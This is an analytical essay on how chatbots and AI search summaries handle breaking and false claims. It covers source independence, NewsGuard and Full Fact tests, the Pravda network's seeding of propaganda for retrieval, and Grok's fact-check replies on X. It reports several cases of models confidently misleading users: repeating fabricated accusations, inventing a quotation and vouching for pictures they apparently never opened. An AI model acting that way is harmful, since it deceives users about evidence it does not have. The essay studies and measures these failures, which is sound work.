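The reporter closest to a county election dispute may work for a small paper with no reliability rating, while a well-known national outlet summarises her story a day later. Software that ranks pages by these ratings alone would put the summary first.

Independence can matter more than the number of pages. Suppose that a claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone searches, and that a report of it is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four:

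new odds = old odds × 4ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of independent reports. A chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 and bring them to 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Now suppose that four of the outlets simply copied the fifth. They would have carried the story whether or not the fifth had got it right, so only the original report counts. The odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. A model that counts pages would treat the two cases alike.

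If an outlet is just as likely to publish a story when it is false as when it is true, its report is no evidence for the claim. A claim with a 20% probability of being true would still have that probability after a hundred such reports.

News outlets often copy from each other. For example, IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026) gives two audience figures for the fabricated accusation against James Talarico, the Senate candidate in Texas. It credits one figure to Meduza, which cited NBC News, and the other to the San Antonio Current, which cited The New York Times. A search could return articles from all five outlets, but at most two would be original reports. A reader can trace these figures because each outlet named its source, which many websites don't do.

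### Which sites the models cite

DeVerna and colleagues recorded the links in the answers of two GPT-4o models with web search. The table shows how often the answers included any link, and how often they linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim.

| Model and input | Any link | PolitiFact's article on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, search | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini, search and summaries | 59% | 45% |
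| GPT-4o, search | 64% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, search and summaries | 72% | 59% |

When the models gave a link, they linked to the original fact-check at least 70% of the time. But between 28% and 41% of answers had no link, so a user could not have checked where the verdict came from. Besides PolitiFact, the models often cited FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and government sites.

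The researchers then looked up two scores for each site. The first was NewsGuard's reliability rating, which journalists assign to the site as a whole on a scale from 0 to 100. The second was a measure of political leaning based on who shared the site's links on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, ranging from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The most common combination was a reliability of 100 and a leaning of −0.3, which are PolitiFact's scores. The models generally cited sites with high ratings and a more Democratic audience, even when the researchers left PolitiFact out.

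DeVerna and colleagues suggest two reasons why the cited sites lean left. The model or its search software may favour such sites, or the information on the web may be uneven, for instance if accurate outlets tend to have left-leaning audiences. Their data can't show which is right, because they cover only the pages the models cited, not the full search results. If the full results leaned the same way, the model's choices would be an unlikely cause. Even then, the search engine might have passed over equally accurate pages from other sites. The score also describes a site's audience, so a site that Democrats like to share may still report neutrally.

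The researchers repeated the analysis with a second list of quality ratings and got a similar result. That adds only a little evidence, because the team behind the second list had found that different sets of ratings largely agree. The cited sites were also highly reliable partly because every claim in the test already had a PolitiFact article, and other fact-checkers had probably written about many of the claims too.

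An answer can link to a good site and still make claims that the page doesn't support. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine factual statements in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Google replied that its overviews sometimes combine several pages.

### The accusation against James Talarico

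On 20 October 2026, an account on X posted a video in which a man accused Talarico, a former middle-school teacher, of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. The account used the name of a real former student, but the man in the video was someone else. The real student told a fact-checking site that Talarico had never abused him, as Mother Jones' *Putin is meddling in the midterms to help Trump* (2026) reports.

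The account was about a month old and had few followers. Automated accounts shared the post, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings shared it too. One video had roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Several research groups attributed it to Storm-1516, a Russian operation that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024. X suspended the account by late the next day, but copies were still circulating a week later.

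The video was very weak evidence, even though it was recent and seemed to come from the victim himself. The account had no record of accurate posts, and every repost depended on the same video, so the hundreds of thousands of views and shares added no further evidence.

Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it, but cited fact-checkers when AFP asked after it had been debunked. Google said the problem "was addressed as our systems quickly updated to surface the latest reporting". Microsoft blamed a "rapidly developing situation" and said Copilot identified the claim as fabricated once more information became available.

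According to both replies, the problem was fixed when journalists investigated the claim and published their findings, and search engines picked them up. Neither company told AFP that it had changed how its products treat a serious accusation from an unknown account. AFP ran its test too late to detect such a change. A better test would use the next fabrication, in the hours before anyone has debunked it.

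### NewsGuard's wider tests

NewsGuard also tests chatbots regularly. In a typical round, it takes ten false claims from the news and prompts the chatbot about each in three ways: asking whether the claim is true ("innocent"), assuming that it is ("leading"), and asking the chatbot to write it up as fact ("malign"). The table combines figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*, the June 2025 round of NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). For the two August rounds, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

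| Round | Repeated the falsehood | Gave no answer | Refuted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | more than 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard stressed that the rate of repeated falsehoods had nearly doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%, and attributed this to chatbots searching the web instead of refusing to answer. But the share of correct refutations also rose, from 51% to 65%. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, about 14 became correct answers and 17 became false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and for accusations against a candidate, a false answer is probably much worse. Excluding refusals, the share of answers that repeated the falsehood also rose, from 26% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Web search isn't the only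 possible cause, because the chatbots may have been refusing the harder questions before, and both the claims and the models had changed.

Individual chatbots' scores are rough. In the June round, each chatbot gave 30 answers, so a single answer changed its score by 3.3 percentage points. The August 2025 scores of 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini would correspond to three and five answers out of 30.

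These figures also aren't error rates for fact-checking. A chatbot that correctly answered every innocent and leading prompt but complied with every malign one would still fail 33% of the time. NewsGuard tests only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. Such a test can't detect errors like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture.

NewsGuard has published several narrower results in 2026. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when NewsGuard asked questions as an ordinary user would, and it cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, repeated about half of the state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to refute pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time. Leading chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes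 the difference to the dominance of state-sponsored content in Mandarin, which could affect both the pages a model retrieves and the text it learned from.

A joint test by NPR and NewsGuard in July 2026 came closer to ordinary fact-checking because it used no malign prompts. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries, which Russia had shelled.

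The short AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's refuted most of the falsehoods, but Microsoft Bing's failed to refute most of them. NPR also measured how often each tool failed to challenge a falsehood in any way. The chatbots did better on this measure than an ordinary page of search results, and the summaries did worse. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. Such context can mislead. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France attributed a false story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

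When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When sources copy one another, tracing a report to its origin in this way is more useful than counting how many sources repeat it.

### Seeded propaganda or missing coverage?

Some propagandists publish the same false stories across many sites and languages so that a search returns several pages that appear to agree. Researchers call this "LLM grooming" when it is aimed at language models. The pages could enter a model's training data, but retrieval is quicker because a model with web search can use a page soon after it appears.

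The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites run from Moscow. It only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Even together, the sites therefore add no evidence for the claims they copy.

For *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network, again using innocent, leading and malign prompts, and collected 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time, and seven of them cited specific Pravda articles, as UNITED24 Media reports. In a follow-up that May, *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), NewsGuard reported a failure rate of 24%, which included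 answers that neither repeated nor refuted the story.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a different conclusion. They put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). In a passage quoted by Pulse-Z, the researchers say that the chatbots mostly cited these sites to debunk their content, and that the references were concentrated in answers to questions mainstream outlets had hardly covered. They attribute the references to "data voids", gaps in credible information that dubious pages fill by default. They think NewsGuard's figure was high because it asked specific questions about obscure topics.

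The 33% and 5% figures contradict each other less than they appear to. If NewsGuard used its three prompt styles equally, a third of its prompts asked for propaganda outright. Its figure also includes every answer that repeated a story the network had carried, whichever page the chatbot had used. The network copies other outlets, so some of those answers could have come from the original source. Alyukov and colleagues describe their study as small, and its 13 prompts can't cover many obscure stories.

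The two explanations are also compatible, as Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, points out. Seeding works best on topics that few other sources cover. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. He hadn't, but six repeated the story, which came from Storm-1516 and had spread through the Pravda network. Few outlets outside Moldova had reason to write about it. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich likewise told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

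Researchers could measure the network's own effect by asking the same questions twice, once with its pages removed from the search results. Neither the 33% nor the 8% comes from such a comparison. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, but a lack of good coverage could have caused both the citations and the failures.

For breaking claims, the dispute matters less than the point both sides agree on. A new fabrication starts in a data void, because only the people spreading it have written about it. The Talarico video got into three AI tools without the help of 150 websites.

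### Filtering sources, and what it costs

The simplest filter is a list of approved outlets, such as the 17 sites from which ClaimCheck accepts existing fact-checks. Such a list would have kept out the anonymous X account and the Pravda network. A list of banned sites is weaker, because the same material can reappear at another address. After Copilot stopped quoting Pravda's websites in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, according to The Decoder.

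Local news illustrates both the benefit and the main drawback of approved source lists. Shortly before the midterms, NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described 37 sites that promoted mostly Democratic candidates and appeared to have a single operator. Ten posed as local news outlets, including the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 stories were all about the same candidate. NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about races that the sites covered, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited the network every time.

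The operator had hidden who was behind the sites and had chosen which facts to include. Checking the articles sentence by sentence might not have revealed this, because many of them linked to voting records and mainstream news. A list of approved sources would exclude these sites, but it would also exclude a real newspaper founded that autumn, which may be the only good source on a city council race.

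Gemini cited none of these sites but declined to answer seven of the 37 questions. The sites didn't appear on the first page of Google's ordinary search results either, so the difference probably comes from Google's website ranking rather than Gemini's judgment. NPR asked each question only once, so another run could give different numbers.

A list of approved outlets also doesn't help if the model can't open their pages. NewsGuard reported in 2024 that 67% of top news sites asked AI companies not to crawl them. A developer may have to pay publishers for access, and local papers will probably be the last to get such deals.

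With reliability ratings, unlike a list, a system can give more weight to a site that scores 95 than to one that scores 60 without discarding either. NewsGuard said in 2023 that its ratings covered more than 35,000 sources and over 95% of online engagement with news. The rest probably includes many small local outlets, because few people read them. The developer has to decide how to treat unrated sites. If the system ignores them, it loses true local stories, but if it gives them an average score, the Kalamazoo Beacon gets that score too. Ratings for whole sites are also of little use on X, where an election office and an impostor share a domain. If highly rated sites do tend to have Democratic audiences, stricter thresholds would strengthen the lean that DeVerna and colleagues found.

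Some evidence suggests that better sources help. NewsGuard tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims, with three prompts for each claim. Gemini repeated a falsehood in 14 of its 60 answers, ChatGPT in 13, and Amazon's Alexa+ in none. NewsGuard concluded that access to accurate news can prevent chatbots from spreading false claims. But the assistants differ in much more than their news sources, and NewsGuard has an interest in this conclusion because it rates news sites. DeVerna and colleagues recommend that web search prioritize high-quality fact-checking material, which can help only after somebody has checked the claim.

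A third remedy is to require corroboration. In the earlier example, with a starting probability of 20%, one report raises the probability to 50%, two independent reports to 80%, three to 94% and four to 98.5%. A service with a 95% threshold would therefore need four. This rule would have blocked the Talarico accusation, which had one source. It would also block a true accusation that only one careful newspaper had reported, after months of investigation. If that paper's reports are 20 times more likely to appear when a claim is true, its single story raises the probability from 20% to 83%, more than two ordinary reports do. So a system should weigh each report by its quality instead of requiring a fixed number.

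The software must also detect copies, or it will count 37 sites run by one operator as 37 separate confirmations. It can group pages that share their wording, their owner or the source they quote, but this requires opening more pages and takes longer. It will still miss some shared origins, such as two reporters who relied on the same unnamed official.

The delay is short for a major event. The Associated Press reported Maduro's capture the same morning, and other newsrooms could seek their own confirmation within hours. But a vote in a small town may never get a second independent report. A strict rule would then permanently return "not enough information", even if the only reporter there had described the vote accurately.

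## Claims that nobody has checked yet

In the first hours after a fabrication such as the accusation against James Talarico appears, a search finds only the original post and copies of it. The results for a true scandal can look the same that early. Ranking sources better doesn't help distinguish the two, because nobody has yet published a page that confirms or refutes the claim.

### Correct and justified verdicts

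A verdict is correct if it matches the facts. It is justified if the evidence available at the time supports it as firmly as the judge states it. A judge that rejects every accusation against a politician is correct about the fabricated ones, but not justified, because it has no evidence against them. A judge that accepts a careful newspaper's report is justified, even if the paper retracts the report a month later.

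Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a post that Facebook kept updating, records how the company treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. On 8 February 2021, Facebook added the claim that the disease was "man-made or manufactured" to the debunked claims it removed, alongside claims that vaccines are toxic or cause autism. (Lu and Setiawan date the removals to April 2020, which is when Rosen first published the post.) On 26 May 2021, Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin. The experts' view of the evidence had changed between those dates, although the claim and the actual origin of the disease had not.

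Nobody can say yet whether "false" was the correct verdict. An advisory group of 27 experts studied the origin of SARS-CoV-2 for more than three years, and WHO (2025) warned when announcing the group's report that much of the information needed to evaluate every hypothesis was still missing. The group concluded that most of the published evidence supports an animal origin but that a laboratory leak remains possible, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive*. NDTV's *World Health Body Urges US To Share Covid Origins Intel* reports that in early 2026 the WHO still had no conclusion, while the American government had officially embraced the leak theory.

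People can judge whether Facebook's verdict was justified without knowing where Covid came from. Facebook had consulted the WHO before it acted. In March 2021 a joint report by the WHO and China called a lab leak "extremely unlikely", according to The Express Tribune's *WHO says all Covid origin theories still open*. But critics said that the investigators had lacked access and had not seriously evaluated the leak theory, and even "extremely unlikely" is weaker than "debunked". The evidence in early 2021 could support "unlikely" or "not enough information", but it was weaker than the evidence against the claim that vaccines cause autism, which researchers had tested in large studies.

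The wording of the claim matters too. A natural virus can escape from a laboratory that is studying it, so evidence for a leak is not evidence that anyone made the virus. Facebook's rule covered only the claim that the virus was man-made. A judge that treats the two claims as one will apply its verdict on one to the other.

### Scoring what was knowable

Researchers can score a judge's verdict on a breaking claim against what later turned out to be true, or against what the evidence supported when the judge answered. The main argument for the second method is that the first can reward luck. Suppose 100 accusations appear in a month, and the early evidence gives each a 20% chance of being true. About 80 will turn out false. Once the outcomes are known, a judge that always answered "false" scores about 80%, and one that always answered "not enough information" scores zero. Yet the first judge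 could not tell the true accusations from the false ones, and it rejected every true one. If most of the next month's accusations are true, its score will drop sharply even though it answers the same way.

A second reason is fairness to the model. PolitiFact rates politicians' statements on the information known at the time, and researchers should grade a model's verdicts on those statements the same way. Otherwise they would mark a model down for failing to predict a document that a court released three weeks later.

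The objection to grading a chatbot's answer by the evidence available at the time is that users need the truth. Somebody who has to vote on Tuesday, or decide whether to leave a city under attack, gains nothing from a wrong answer that was reasonable when the chatbot gave it. This standard can also excuse a chatbot that did not search hard, unless somebody establishes what a thorough search would have found. That is laborious because websites edit and delete pages.

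Scores for probabilities go some way towards meeting both demands. If the judge states the probability *p* that the claim is true, researchers can wait for the outcome and calculate

penalty = (*p* − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This is known as the Brier score. With evidence that supports 20%, a judge that says 20% has an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. One that says 0% has an average penalty of 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0² = 0.20, and one that says 50% has 0.25. The judge does best on average by stating the probability that the evidence supports, even though researchers score it only against the truth. This works over many claims that somebody eventually settles. It can't be used on the origin of COVID-19, because there is still no outcome to put into the formula.

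The objection is right about what users want, but no scoring rule can make a judge report facts that nobody has established. A rule can reasonably require a verdict no firmer than the evidence, and a correction when the evidence changes. Chatbots rarely go back to a user with a correction, though in principle they could. Rosen describes how Facebook, from December 2020, notified people who had interacted with COVID-19 posts that it later removed.

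A harder problem is deciding who must have been able to find something out for it to count as knowable. A reporter can phone a council and learn in ten minutes whether a poster is genuine, but a language model with web search usually can't make that call and may have no other way to find out.

### Before and after a fact-check

From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on claims after its reporters had worked out the answers but before they had published them. For each claim, the reporters wrote a neutral question of the kind a reader might ask, and put it to several models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. They used the API to query Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5.

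In the first five months Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Each entry in its lists is one claim, and several models often made the same mistake. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication and seven after it:

| Model | Wrong answers before publication | Wrong answers after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
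| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

These numbers can't be turned into error rates, because Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions. For example, 60 wrong answers would be 12% of the total if it asked five models 100 questions each, but only 3% if it asked them 400 each.

Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concerned an image or a video. Three of the five models said that an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real. Grok mistook a clip of a burning building in Glasgow for the result of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv and supplied a broadcaster, a date and a street. A user would probably take this much detail as a sign that ChatGPT had traced the video.

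In most of the errors, the models accepted something fake or miscaptioned, whereas models that judge written claims from memory tend to reject too much. The trial doesn't contradict that finding, because Full Fact, like NewsGuard, mostly asks about things that are false. In a few errors, the models rejected something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that genuine footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and Grok denied that the party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

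Many of these items could have been checked before Full Fact published anything. The market fire was from 2020, and four models mistook video of a September 2025 march for a London march in May 2026. Older copies of this kind of footage are often online, and a judge that could search by image might have found them. The fake pictures were harder to check because there may have been no earlier copy to find.

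After Full Fact published its articles, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave a correct answer, as did the two that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for a victory celebration. Grok no longer presented an unrelated lease notice from Manchester City Council as proof of secret government preparations. Grok and a Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected two other errors, about burning ambulances and about a House of Commons confrontation that never happened.

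Five errors stayed, at least in some models:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the market fire AI-generated.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave the wrong year for the London march.
- Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a protest about the cost of living.
- Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

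The sixth error was new. Full Fact had asked whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly said no, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused the country of having "lost its moral compass". When Full Fact asked again after publication, Grok dropped the invented quotation but said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, even though his position had been public record for months. The published article seems to have corrected the original error, which concerned a claim that nobody had yet debunked in print. It did not correct the error about the mayor, which most likely came from a gap in Grok's training data.

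The articles may not account for the whole fall from 60 wrong answers to seven. Full Fact doesn't say that it repeated every question to every model. For the Artemis image, it reports the later answers of Grok and the Gemini models but not ChatGPT's. Other outlets may have debunked the same items in the meantime, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question without any new evidence. If Full Fact had asked each question twice before publication, it could have estimated how many errors disappear by chance.

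### The companies' objections

Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models "through a developer channel" that doesn't represent how most people use AI. It added that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. The criticism about out-of-date models is somewhat fair for the two Gemini 2.5 models, but less so for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to the generation that Full Fact describes as Google's most recent. The retest provides little evidence about how Gemini handles breaking claims, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when the fact-checks were already online.

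OpenAI also objected that the trial used the API, which does not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Its second, more serious objection was that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may never have seen the picture it was asked about. Some answers suggest this happened. When asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the back of a bus and ChatGPT described a car boot sale. The trial therefore can't establish how well these models recognise fakes. But a model that can't open a picture should tell the user, whether the question comes through the API or a chat app, and these models instead described pictures or vouched for them.

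Full Fact gives a fair reason for its choice: outsiders can't tell which version of a model an app is running. X did not respond to Full Fact's questions about Grok.

### How quickly a check can arrive

Fact-checkers can sometimes check a new claim within hours. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. Videos from the school spread, and several posts claimed the footage came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. The Persian-language fact-checker Factnameh began tracing the videos in the first hours and confirmed that key ones did show the school.

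Grok relied on this work almost at once. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted three Grok replies on X that mentioned Factnameh on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. The total reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April, and nearly two thirds of those replies came in the first two days. This is a fact-checker's account of its own influence. It counts only replies that named Factnameh, so it doesn't show how many replies about the war drew on no fact-check. Factnameh published 92 checks and reports in those 40 days, far fewer than the number of claims in circulation.

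A chatbot may not be able to read a fact-check even after it is published. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block the programs AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

### A minute for Grok, hours for a note

X's correction system, Community Notes, lets users write notes on posts they consider misleading. Other users rate the notes, and a note appears under the post only if people who usually rate differently agree that it is helpful. This takes time, whereas Grok answers as soon as somebody tags it. *Fact-check?* compares Community Notes and Grok on posts from January and February 2026 where users had asked Grok questions such as "is this true?".

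Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds. Seven months later, 84.4% of the 29,294 posts in the final sample had no Community Note of any kind. Users had written at least one note on the other 4,565, but X displayed a note on 968, or 3.3% of all the posts.

| | First note written | First note displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 4,565 | 968 |
| Before the first question to Grok | 45.5% | 5.7% |
| Within an hour of that question, or earlier | 55.2% | 11.4% |
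| Within a day of that question, or earlier | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| Median delay after that question | 0.5 hours | 7.3 hours |

Somebody had often drafted a correction before the first user asked Grok, and most of the delay came afterwards, while other users rated it. Those ratings can keep wrong corrections from being published. In October 2025, a draft note wrongly claimed that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz posted the accusation, as Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports. Grok's answers appear in public without any such review.

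The 84.4% may overstate the share of posts that nobody had checked, because newspapers or professional fact-checkers may have covered some of them. Many of the posts were also accurate, and X's rules don't allow notes that confirm a post to be displayed, so a user who doubts a true post will never see a note confirming it. But even among the posts that Grok judged false, about three quarters had no note.

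Grok seldom withheld a verdict because of this uncertainty. Among the 24,439 posts with a recovered answer, it rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave no grounds. Readers can't tell whether an answer without a named source is justified, even if it is correct.

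*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), an earlier study of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, suggests that users are slower than the chatbot. Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, but users who wanted something verified typically asked about six hours after the post appeared. By then journalists may have reported on a major event, though probably not on a rumour about a local candidate. The first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post. On 85.7% of the posts that eventually had one, somebody had asked Grok before the note was visible. Few others saw the answer, since the median reply was displayed only 44 times.

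Grok may also be reducing the number of human checks. Zhou and Hou used Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project activity for the three months after, then compared the projection with what happened. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Three months of data is weak evidence that Grok caused the drop, and Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of questions to Grok about a post and whether it later had a helpful note. If Grok is replacing notes, it will have fewer of them to draw on. AI contributors also wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, up from 11% in December.

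### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied nearly 1.7 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. For 100 of the posts, it compared the chatbots' verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the later version with 188 posts, which *Fact-check?* describes, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers (57.9%) nearly as often as they agreed with one another (59.3%).

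The change between versions doesn't show that Grok improved, because a share near 55% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points with 100 posts and about seven with 188. The 57.9% agreement also doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42%. The fact-checkers in the later version could choose between true, false and uncertain, and they often disagreed among themselves about which label to give a post.

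Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so at least one of them was wrong about roughly one post in seven. The remaining third were milder disagreements. *Fact-check?* reports that Perplexity confirmed 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts that Perplexity could not resolve or judged mixed. This agreement is only modest reassurance, because both chatbots can be wrong about the same post.

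Timing affects all of these scores. The fact-checkers assessed the posts after the chatbots had answered, and could use evidence that had appeared in the meantime. Some of Grok's disagreements with them may therefore have been justified when it replied. Versions of Grok that Renault and colleagues used through the API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and not significantly less than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The API versions may be better, but if the researchers ran them months after the posts appeared, these versions may also have found articles published after the public bot answered.

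An overall rate therefore doesn't show how far to trust Grok in the first hour. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* advises against relying on Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news or images of conflict, even though its verdicts may be right more often than wrong across many posts. Mistakes in that hour matter because such verdicts can change people's minds. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by language models shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

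Researchers could measure the early verdicts separately, since posts, replies and published fact-checks all carry timestamps. They would group Grok's replies by whether they came before or after the first fact-check of a claim, then compare agreement in the two groups. They would also need fact-checkers to rate each early reply twice, once using everything now known and once using only the pages that were online when Grok answered.

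## Withholding a verdict and judging without the facts

Grok gave a verdict on almost every post that X users asked it about in early 2026, although most of the posts never had a Community Note. A model that can't find adequate evidence could instead withhold its verdict, which researchers call abstention. It could also look for clues in the claim's wording, since many falsehoods use the same methods of persuasion.

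### When a verdict is worth the risk

Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and an abstention earns 0. A judge that is right with probability *p* can expect a verdict to earn

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

points. This is above 0 when *p* + *pc* > *c*, so the judge should give a verdict only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

Suppose a right verdict gains 1 point and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong verdict loses 4 points, the judge should answer only when it is more than 80% confident. If a wrong verdict loses 9, the threshold is 90%. With only two labels, true and false, the judge can always pick the likelier one and be at least 50% confident, so abstaining can raise its expected score only if a wrong verdict loses more points than a right one gains.

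The two possible errors can carry different penalties. Suppose the judge loses 19 points for calling a false accusation true, because that could ruin an innocent candidate, but only 4 for calling a true one false. It should then answer "true" only if the accusation is more than 95% likely to be true, and "false" only if it is less than 20% likely. In between, it should abstain. For a report that a city is under attack, the larger penalty would probably be for calling a true report false, since people who wrongly dismiss the report may stay in danger.

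Most fact-checking experiments measure accuracy, which penalizes a wrong verdict no more than an abstention when the claim has a definite answer. This is equivalent to setting *c* to 0, which makes any guess worthwhile. *OpenFC*'s training reward also deducted nothing for a wrong verdict.

### Confidence about unseen events

The rule depends on the judge's real chance of being right, but a developer has only an estimate, such as the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on each of 100 claims, so it judges them all, with *c* = 4. If it gets 90 right, it scores 90 − 4 × 10 = 50. If it gets only 60 right, it scores 60 − 4 × 40 = −100, which is worse than if it had abstained every time.

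This kind of overconfidence is a particular risk with events the model has never read about, even if its stated confidence matches its accuracy on older facts. If the model is overconfident by a constant amount, raising the confidence threshold for giving a verdict solves the problem, but no threshold helps if the model is as confident when it rejects real news as when it rejects a hoax.

The right level of confidence also depends on the mix of true and false claims. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* analyses 214,646 claims from ClaimReview, of which fact-checkers rated 76.3% false and 4.3% true. Excluding the rest, whose ratings were unclear or mixed, about 95% were rated false. A judge that knew only this could answer "false" to each of these claims with 95% confidence, and that confidence would be accurate. If half of the claims were true, the same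 judge would lose 150 points per 100 claims at *c* = 4. The posts that people ask Grok about may be closer to an even mix, since Grok rated about as many of them true as false.

Models differ greatly in how often they abstain on unseen events. In the test by Pęzik and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B answered 68% of the questions about events after its last drop in accuracy, and got at most about 10% of all the questions fully right. At *c* = 4, it would score at most about 10 − 4 × 58 = −222 per 100 questions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of such questions, so it could lose at most 20 points.

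A model that abstains more often doesn't necessarily judge the remaining claims better. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained more often on newer claims but was still no better than chance on those it did judge.

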